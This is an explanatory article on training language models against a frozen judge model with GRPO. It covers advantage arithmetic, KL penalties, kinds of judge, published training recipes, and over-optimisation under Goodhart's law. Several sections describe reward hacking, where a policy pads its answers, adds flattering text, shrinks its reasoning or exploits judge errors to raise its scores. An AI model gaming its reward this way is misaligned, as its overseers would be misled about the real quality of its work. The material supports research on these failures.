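# Using a frozen judge model to score training rollouts, and the risk of over-optimising against it

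## How a frozen judge's scores train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A program can score some attempts, such as a sum with a known answer. Most writing, advice and explanation can't be checked this way, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to score them. The judge is frozen if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which determine a model's behaviour) stay the same while the first model, the policy, trains on its scores.

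Developers use the judge's score as a proxy for the quality of an answer, which they usually cannot measure directly. Training on the score works as long as higher scores go with better answers. With enough training, scores can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call training past that point over-optimisation. Most of the evidence about it comes from controlled experiments in 2025 and 2026 on models with up to about 32 billion weights, and the results may differ for the largest commercial systems.

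### One training step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a now-common form of the loop. For each prompt, such as a medical question, the policy writes 16 separate answers. Each complete answer, including any reasoning written along the way, is a rollout. The rollouts differ because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of possibilities. The judge, OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-4o-mini, reads each rollout alongside about 30 weighted criteria for that question and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The rollout's score is the share of the total weight that it earned. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly and moves on to other prompts. The main comparisons covered 600 such steps, or about 1.3 passes through the training prompts.

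To turn scores into changes, the algorithm needs to know which scores count as good. A 6 is a fine result on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra model to predict the score that a prompt should bring. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the extra model and compares each rollout with the others in its group. If rollout i has score rᵢ, its advantage is

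Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where n is the number of rollouts for the prompt and std is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of their spread. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable the next time a similar prompt comes up, and a negative one makes them less probable. The larger the number, the harder the push.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. When the judge scores a 500-word answer above its group's average, the update therefore pushes up the probability of everything in it, including the correct diagnosis, the bullet points and the polite opening. Over many groups, the effects on features unrelated to the score tend to average out, while features that go with high scores become more common, whether or not a careful reader would have valued them. The process is gradual because GRPO also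 limits each update. It takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

### An example with four rollouts

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A to D, and a fair judge scores them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6. The squared distances from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, or 1.41.

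| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Every score 2 too high | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Only D overrated | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Advantages | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

A judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm, because subtracting the group average removes the extra points. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a similar point about pass-or-fail checkers in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring. If a checker passes wrong answers at a fixed rate, regardless of their content, part of the effect is a constant that the subtraction also removes. The rest of the effect is a smaller gap between the expected scores of right and wrong answers, which weakens the training signal.

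The last two rows show the dangerous case. The judge makes one mistake, scoring D, the worst answer, 7 instead of 4, and the update now makes D more likely. It also makes B and C less likely, even though they are better than D and their scores have not changed. D's advantage becomes positive once its score passes 6.67, the average of the other three. With a smaller error, the update would still have made D less likely, but by less.

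Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. When the rollouts are about equally good, a small difference in the judge's scores therefore affects the update as much as a large one would, even if it comes from noise or a bias towards headings. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. If all the scores in a group are identical, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong.

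A judge's errors matter to training when they differ between rollouts of the same prompt. A judge that overrates every answer about cardiology is harmless in this respect. If it adds half a point for a bulleted list, the policy can learn to write lists, because some rollouts will contain one and others will not. A single misjudged answer does little damage, because the next group may contain an error in the other direction. Damage builds up when the judge gives the same kind of answer the same undeserved credit every time. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistaken approvals.

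### The KL penalty

Many versions of the loop add a second term that holds the policy near the model it started as. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x and a rollout y, write π(y|x) for the probability that the current policy produces y, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over rollouts that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of this kind of training to language models, took the penalty directly off the score:

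R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the judge's score, R is the reward that the policy trains on, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. In one of their summarising tasks, β was 0.1, on a scale where the scores of the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. A rollout that had become ten times as likely as at the start would lose 0.23 points. Making each of fifty tokens only 5% more likely is enough to produce that tenfold increase. DeepSeekMath moved the penalty from the reward to the training objective, which keeps the advantage formula simple, and set β to 0.04.

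Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy's outputs varied and partly to keep them in the range where the judge's scores are valid, since the judge had learned from text that the starting model wrote. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent. People had rated only how cheerful or vivid a passage was, so a policy trained only for cheerfulness would have drifted into incoherent text. The penalty does not correct the judge's errors, but it makes them harder for the policy to exploit. However, the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, lists two of GRPO's successors, DAPO and GSPO, with no KL term in their objectives.

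### Why a model does the scoring

Scoring with an answer key or a set of software tests takes less compute than using a judge and is often more accurate. But Liu and colleagues note that such checks need a reference answer or a precise specification, and many tasks have neither. For example, there is no answer key for medical advice to a worried parent or for an account of a research field. Even when a key exists, it usually covers only the final answer, not the steps that led to it.

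People could score such work, but not as fast as training requires. Yang and colleagues have 29,418 science prompts. At 16 rollouts each, one pass through them requires 470,688 gradings, each against about 27 criteria. Even at an optimistic one minute per answer, one person would need some 7,800 hours, close to four years of full-time work. Training would also have to wait for the scores at every step. The volume limits the choice of judge model too. The stronger model that Yang and colleagues used for occasional checks cost twenty times as much as gpt-4o-mini, too much for grading every rollout.

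Using a model in place of a human scorer predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, fitted a reward model to the choices, and used that model to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. For their style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to fit a reward model, which then scored two million continuations. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's in at least 86% of comparisons.

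Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this approach to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used instruction-following models. They fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations, fitted a reward model to human rankings, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores, using prompts without human labels for that last stage. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) fitted reward models to preferences from another AI model instead of from people. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the separately fitted reward model with a general language model, which they prompted to award up to five points, one for each of five listed qualities, and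 to justify its total briefly. The judge of Yang and colleagues is also a general-purpose model with written criteria, though reward models that output only a number are still in use.

### Why the judge usually stays fixed

The training loop does not require a frozen judge. Christiano and colleagues kept retraining theirs while the policy learned, and so did Ziegler and colleagues in their first summarising experiments. Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop because collecting human choices, fitting the reward model and training the policy all ran at once, and a bug in any of the three broke the whole run. They could often debug only by switching the live system off. They also tended to discover careless labellers late, sometimes after the bad labels had shaped the reward model. They planned to work in batches instead, where they would collect choices, fit the reward model, train the policy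 with the reward model frozen, and repeat with fresh samples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed that pattern.

Freezing the judge also saves computation. A frozen judge needs no gradients, which are used to update a model's weights, and if it outputs only a number, it needs one pass over each finished rollout. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this pass as taking considerably less computation than generating the rollout. A judge that writes an assessment before scoring needs more, but keeping either kind of judge up to date would take additional training and, in most designs, new labels on the policy's latest outputs. Teams that rent a judge through a company's interface, as Yang and colleagues did, do not have its weights, so a fixed judge is their default.

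Freezing the judge also keeps the policy's target stable during training. Christiano and colleagues chose their training algorithm partly because it tolerates a changing reward. *RRC* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically for judges that score a rollout by comparing it with sample answers. The target stays fixed if the samples come from a fixed model, but if they come from the policy itself, it drifts with every update and the training signal becomes noisier. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) successfully alternates updates to the reward model and the policy, but it reports that earlier algorithms of this type collapsed after some number of batches, and its own method needed a modified update rule to avoid collapsing.

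A fixed judge also keeps scores comparable over time, which helps the people running the training interpret them. If a score of 7 meant one thing at step 50 and another at step 500, they could not tell whether rising scores came from a change in the policy or in the judge. This makes little difference to GRPO's updates, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, where the effect of a uniformly harsher judge would cancel out.

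A frozen judge cannot improve as the policy does. Yuan and colleagues raise this objection, and in their experiments they trained a single model in rounds to act as both. DeepSeekMath says that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient as training proceeds, and reports a clear gain from retraining it on the policy's newer outputs, most of it in the first of two rounds. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh human choices mattered for summarising but not for the simpler style tasks, though they acknowledged that part of the gap might be noise. Christiano and colleagues reported that feedback collected during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A frozen judge keeps any weakness it starts with, and every group of rollouts gives the policy another chance to come across it.

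## What the judge is and what it is shown

A judge's weaknesses depend on how it turns an answer into a score and on what it reads before scoring. Researchers use overlapping names for judges, but most current systems are scalar reward models, generative judges, reasoning judges, rubric judges or a mix of these.

### Types of judge

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a score. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better answer. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, this training relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring answer a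 to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If a scores one point more than b, the predicted chance that a is chosen over b is 73%. A three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, which is how GRPO uses them.

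A generative judge writes its assessment as text, and a program then extracts the score or verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) contrasts these judges, which can write a critique before stating a preference, with scalar models that map a response straight to a number. Some generative judges are general-purpose models prompted to judge, such as the gpt-4o-mini judge of Yang and colleagues. Others are specially trained. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common training method, in which the judge reads two answers, writes critiques and names a winner, then receives a reward of 1 if the winner matches the label and 0 if not. The reward doesn't depend on the critique's quality, so the judge can learn to pick the right winner for the wrong reasons.

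A reasoning judge is a generative judge that reasons at length before giving its verdict. This often makes it more accurate on tests of judging, but doesn't show that it is safer to train against. A rubric judge checks an answer against a list of written criteria, usually specific to the prompt.

One judge can belong to several types. For example, the judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reads two answers, writes its own rubric for the task and then decides which answer is better.

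### Turning criteria into a score

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual rubric score, the share of the total weight that an answer earns, as

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M)

where M is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is the credit the judge gives for it, between 0 and wⱼ.

Suppose the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. The rubric gives 4 points for saying that the green pigment breaks down, 3 for saying that yellow pigments were there all along, 2 for saying that some trees make a new red pigment, and 1 for naming shorter days as a trigger. An answer that covers only the green pigment and the shorter days scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. If it also hints at the yellow pigments, a judge that allows partial credit might add 1.5 points, raising the score to 0.65.

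Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version in *Grad2Reward*, where the judge answers only true or false for each criterion. They divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, which allows criteria with negative weights, such as a penalty for dangerous advice.

Bhattarai and colleagues argue for partial credit because most answers early in training are flawed, and intermediate scores let the algorithm distinguish a partly correct answer from a useless one. They also show that splitting a judgment into criteria reduces random error. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of W²/Σwⱼ², where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and W is the total weight. For the autumn rubric, that factor is 100/30, or 3.3. They note that systematic errors do not average out this way.

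Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where partial credit did worse than all-or-nothing scoring. Some of the company's instruction-following tasks have about 22 criteria each, and the policy earned a reward of 1 if it met every required criterion and 0 otherwise. This led to more fully completed tasks than averaging the criteria did. The standard is demanding, since a policy that met each of 22 criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet them all only about a third of the time. Reflection's policy could already follow instructions fairly well, which probably helped. With a weaker policy, many groups of rollouts would contain only zeros, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

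### The expected score

A generative judge that marks out of 10 contains more information than the number it prints. Before printing, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each possible score. Weighting each score by its probability gives an expected score:

expected score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

where the sums run over the valid scores s. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6. For another answer, it gives a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 both times, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.6.

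*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses the expected score to evaluate models, not to train them. It takes the 20 most likely tokens at the position of the score, keeps the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It discards the response if those numbers had less than 25% of the probability before rescaling. As a training reward, the expected score would break ties within a group, but GRPO could then amplify meaningless differences.

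### Two meanings of "unified"

Some researchers call a judge unified because it covers several media and tasks. Wang, Zang and colleagues built UnifiedReward to assess generated images, generated videos, and answers to questions about images or videos (*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, 2025). They combined existing preference datasets into about 236,000 examples and fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an open model that reads images, video and text, on them. The judge learned to score single outputs and to choose between two.

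Training the judge on several tasks together improved its accuracy. A judge trained only on answers about images was right 47.4% of the time on a benchmark for that task, against 66.1% for the judge trained on all the tasks. Training the single-task judge for as many steps as the other raised its accuracy only to 49.0%, which rules out longer training as the explanation. But the extra steps repeated the same examples, so much of the gain may come from the wider variety of data. The balance between tasks also mattered. When the team kept 10,000 examples of video generation and raised each of the other three tasks from 10,000 to 30,000, accuracy on video generation fell from 71.5% to 69.8%.

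Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward's scores to train the policy mainly through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of better and worse outputs rather than online reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they generated ten outputs, split them into five pairs and had the judge pick a winner in each. The judge then scored all ten separately, and the highest-scoring winner and lowest-scoring loser became one training example. All the judging was done before the policy began to change, so the policy could learn the judge's mistakes in the chosen pairs but could not go on to find new ones. Good results with DPO are therefore weak evidence of how reliable a judge would be in GRPO's online training loop.

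The team also tested GRPO on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Training on UnifiedReward's scores improved all three reported automatic measures, though the match between image and caption barely improved. Training on either of two older judges, HPSv2 and PickScore, improved the other two measures but lowered the caption match by about a point. No people rated these images, which matters because reward models for images and video are especially prone to reward hacking, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

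In a follow-up, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added reasoning to the judge, training UnifiedReward-Think in three stages. The model first imitated a small set of reasoning examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then reasoned about a much larger set of comparisons, and the team trained it on the attempts that reached the right verdict. For the comparisons it got wrong, they used GRPO, with one point for the correct format and one for the correct verdict. The judge became more accurate, even when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The reinforcement learning here trained the judge itself against known labels, so it does not test what happens to a policy that trains on the judge's scores.

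Other researchers use "unified" for a judge that scores both the steps of a response and the final result. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give emotional support. Before replying, the model analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state and chooses a strategy. The judge, UnifiReward, checks each of these steps and then the reply. The team worried that separate judges for steps and outcomes would contradict each other, for instance if one approved a plan to comfort the person and the other gave top marks to a reply full of practical advice.

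UnifiReward is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images, fine-tuned on labels that 20 annotators gave to about 4,900 dialogues. It scores every rollout during GRPO training. A rollout earns half a point for each step that UnifiReward marks as true, half a point if UnifiReward rates the final reply at least as good as a reference reply, and one point for a complete format, for a maximum of 3. This is online reinforcement learning, unlike most work with UnifiedReward.

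Combining the two jobs helped only modestly. With the same training data, the unified judge chose the right label for the final reply 53.8% of the time, against 51.1% for a separate outcome judge. Adding dialogues rewritten in a range of personalities raised this to 62.2%. Even then, the judge caught only 30% of the faulty inferences about a person's emotions in the test set, so a policy would usually earn the half point despite making such a mistake. Training with UnifiReward still raised the policy's average on a benchmark of support conversations from 74.0 to 86.6, though two other language models graded it.

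Zhang and colleagues reward parts of an answer without scoring individual steps. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. They use its gradients to measure how much each token contributed to its verdict on a criterion, then divide the reward among the tokens accordingly. They tested the method on a set of research questions, where a stronger model graded the answers. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO.

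### Scoring answers alone or in pairs

A pointwise judge scores each answer alone, and a pairwise judge compares two. GRPO needs a number for every rollout, so developers must convert pairwise verdicts into scores. One method, a baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), compares every pair of rollouts and scores each rollout by the share of its comparisons it wins. With 16 rollouts, that takes 120 comparisons per prompt. *IRPM* (2026) gives the number of comparisons as a reason to train better pointwise judges.

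Reflection AI avoids most of the cost by comparing each rollout with one fixed answer to the same prompt, called the anchor, which another model wrote. Its judge considers nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone, and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly against the rollout to strongly in favour. A program converts the verdict to a score between 0 and 1. When the anchors were too weak, the policy beat nearly all of them from the start, so it had little to learn from.

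The company also tried pointwise scores, but the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo a simple change of scale, so the harm presumably came from real differences becoming small relative to the judge's noise. Using the raw numbers behind the judge's preference, a method related to the expected-score trick, instead exaggerated differences, giving almost the maximum reward for ones that were slight or did not exist.

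UnifiedReward directly compares pointwise scores with pairwise choices, although it trains with DPO. It used the judge to choose training pairs for an image generator. Pointwise scores alone raised the generator's result on PickScore, a separate automatic measure, from 57.8 to 60.9. Pairwise choices alone raised it to 62.9, and using both raised it to 68.3.

Pairwise judges often favour the answer in a particular position, whether first or second. Reflection AI keeps the order the same for all rollouts of a prompt, so the bias affects each rollout about equally and mostly disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. PEER instead randomises the order, which removes the bias on average but can still give one rollout an advantage over another in the same group.

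### What the judge can read

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before their answer, and developers must decide whether the judge reads it. UnifiReward checks the reasoning steps, while Reflection AI's helpfulness judge compares only final answers. Hiding the trace shortens the judge's input and prevents the policy from swaying the judge with its reasoning. But training on the score still changes the trace, because its tokens receive the same advantage as the answer's. The policy can then reason badly, or hardly at all, without penalty if the judge rates the answer highly. Showing the trace helps only if the judge can tell correct reasoning from reasoning that merely sounds convincing.

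The judge may also have information that the policy lacks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two uses of a reward model. When a question had a known free-form answer, the reward model checked whether the response matched that answer. For creative writing and similar tasks, it had only the question and the response. Checking for a match is a much narrower task than assessing quality, and it leaves less room for a pleasant style to affect the score.

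Bhattarai and colleagues used a large model to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions and rubrics. During training, an 8-billion-parameter policy answers each question without seeing the document. A smaller frozen judge reads the answer, the rubric and the relevant passage, so it can catch some false claims that it would otherwise have to check from memory. The trained policy also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

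Reflection AI reports that judges become less reliable as their input gets longer. For some long-document tasks, it therefore generated the documents from databases, so that a program could compute the correct answers and no judge was needed.

### A full recipe: the Indic reasoning model

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, October 2026) describes a complete attempt by the Indian company Gnani.AI to train a model against a judge. The company started from a model with about 32 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. It had already trained this model on tasks with checkable answers and rewarded it for replying in the right language. The company did not release the version trained against the judge.

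The judge was built first, from the open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Its Indian-language training data was nearly 100,000 pairs of answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and Google's Gemini Flash picked the better answer in each pair. The judge reasons about two answers, gives each a helpfulness score and must rank one above the other. It was trained with GRPO. It earned 4 points for a correct ranking, lost points for scores far from the labels, and lost 8 points for a verdict that a program could not read.

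The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. Its lead was largest on the hard questions, where the worse answer is better written. On another test, JudgeBench, its score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when the team limited its output to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes reached the limit before giving a verdict. The team never checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak Indian languages.

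To train the policy, Raj and colleagues generated 16 completions per prompt and arranged them in a ring. The judge compared the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, ending with the sixteenth and the first. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each completion appeared once in each position, which cancelled any preference for the first or second place. But each was compared with only two others, so an average completion could look good if both were poor. The judge was given only the answers, not the reasoning. Separate reward terms covered the script of the answer, repetition and the length of the reasoning.

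The team evaluated the policy after only 20 training steps, to limit how far it had drifted from its starting point. A later checkpoint scored higher with the judge. Relative to the model it started from, the policy at step 20 changed as follows:

| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Broad knowledge, harder version (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| The same in Indian languages (IndicMMLU-Pro) | +6.3 |
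| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Following instructions in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Quoting an answer from a passage (four tests) | −24 to −38 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |

The gains are on tests that do not use this judge, so the judge's leniency alone does not explain them. Part of the improvement may come from the model finishing more answers, since empty and unfinished outputs became rarer on most of the tests the team checked.

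The losses have two causes. In the quoting tests, the policy still found the right phrase about as often as before, but it now put the phrase inside a full sentence. The tests use the F1 score, which penalises extra words. If the right answer is two words long and the policy adds ten more, F1 falls from 1 to 0.29. The longer answer might be fine for a reader, but not for a program that expects only the phrase. The damage to translation was more serious. When the policy was supposed to translate into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often copied the original text instead. The team found the same regressions later in training, so the choice of step 20 did not cause them.

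Hiding the reasoning from the judge also caused the reasoning's length to drift during training, so the team tried a bonus for the shortest trace in each group. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. The team then set a target length and penalised traces that were too short or too long, but the reasoning still shrank by 60% and the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points. Finally, they penalised only traces that exceeded a generous limit.

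They also tried scoring 30% of the prompts with automatic checks of mathematics and multiple-choice answers, but stopped that run after 30 steps. The system discarded uninformative groups, in which all 16 completions were right or all were wrong. This removed 35–49% of the automatically checked groups but none of the judge's groups, because the judge always had to rank one answer above another. The checks therefore supplied only about 20% of the training signal.

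Training the policy to imitate its starting model, using the policy's own outputs, worked better. This recovered 81% of the losses across the six tests where scores had fallen and kept most of the gains in programming and mathematics, though the score for following instructions in English fell by 2.6 points.

### A much larger model, and reasons to avoid a judge

Reflection AI's report on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters of which 23 billion are active at a time, is one of the few public accounts of this kind of training at a large scale. The company used its pairwise judge to train one of the two models it later merged into Beam. In the first attempt, the policy improved early and then collapsed as it exploited the judge. In the second, it stopped improving early, and in the third, it kept improving until training ended. By then, Reflection had introduced stronger judges and anchors,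 subtracted a penalty for length, and added graders that penalised unnecessary follow-up questions and unwarranted refusals. Because several things changed between attempts, it is unclear which mattered most. People preferred the final model to GLM-5.2, a competing open model, 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% the company's automatic evaluation had predicted.

Some laboratories avoid judges wherever a program can check the answer. DeepSeek reports using rules for such questions because rules are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For other questions, it trained its reward model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, which it says reduces the risk of reward hacking on specific tasks.

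Checks run by programs can also miss faults in a response. Reflection AI used short programs to check instructions about length, format and wording, and found that a policy trained on those checks alone satisfied them without doing what the user had asked. The company added a judge to confirm that each response addressed the request. Gnani.AI saw a similar problem in the model it did release, which it trained on four kinds of tasks with checkable answers and no reward for using the right language. The model got better at mathematics and science, but on a reading comprehension test in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

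## What over-optimisation is and what curve it follows

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher score still brings better answers. A policy that was better a few hundred steps earlier can be over-optimised even if it is still better than the model it started as.

The idea comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to steer the economy. Goodhart's law is now best known in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the law, both of which count as over-optimisation. In the weak version, further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, and in the strong version, it does harm.

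### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from chance error. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error. The highest-scoring answers will tend to be good, but they will also tend to be answers where the error was in their favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution and the errors average zero, the expected quality of an answer with a given score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is

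expected quality = average quality + (score − average quality) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is typically only 1.5 points better than average.

*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their makers planned for. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that a judge trained on data in which longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that training pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features dominate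 the score.

*Causal* failure occurs when the policy changes something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may learn to reward length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. This differs from the extremal case, where added length did improve answers up to a point.

*Adversarial* failure involves an agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A policy would fail this way if it learned how the judge behaves and set out to manipulate it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their models, which they considered too weak. Manipulative-looking text does not prove that a policy is deliberately manipulating the judge, because training also makes flattering or misleading phrases more common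 if they happened to score well.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the original law does not seem to have been about chance error. In the formula above, a higher score always goes with higher expected quality, so chance error makes the gains smaller but cannot turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality they observed mainly to extremal failure.

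### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

In other words, some change that raises the score lowers the quality. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

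That reassuring second result depends on the robot following a fixed plan. A language model chooses its words at random, and for policies that can act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Even a judge that puts every answer in the right order can fail this test:

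| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Judge's score | 10 | 8 | 0 |

A policy that always gives answer B has an average score of 8 and an average quality of 5. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time averages 7 on both. Switching from the mixture to always giving B raises the score and lowers the quality. Nearly every judge is therefore hackable in this sense, which limits how much a developer can learn from the label "hackable".

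In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider this definition too restrictive to separate good proxies from bad ones. They call a case reward hacking only if the proxy correlates with the true reward under a starting policy and the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than that starting policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help to manage traffic, with average speed as the proxy for short journeys. Speed is a sensible proxy for ordinary driving, but the optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

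If a policy's quality rises by ten points and then falls by eight, the policy is clearly over-optimised, but it has not hacked its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard because it is still two points better than at the start. In the looser everyday sense, reward hacking means raising the score through behaviour that does not serve the task. This can begin before quality starts to fall, while genuine improvements still outweigh it.

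### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting over-optimisation from a frozen judge rests on four premises:

1. The judge overrates some responses.
2. Training favours whatever scores highest.
3. The policy can reach those responses and repeat them.
4. Nothing in the loop corrects the judge.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that fits all four. A model gives answers A and B 49% of the time each, and answer C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the judge also responds to an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. At the start the judge looks useful, since it prefers A to B and C rarely appears. The table shows how the model changes as training shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, in the proportions that a steadily weaker KL penalty would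 allow.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Light training | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Heavy training | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

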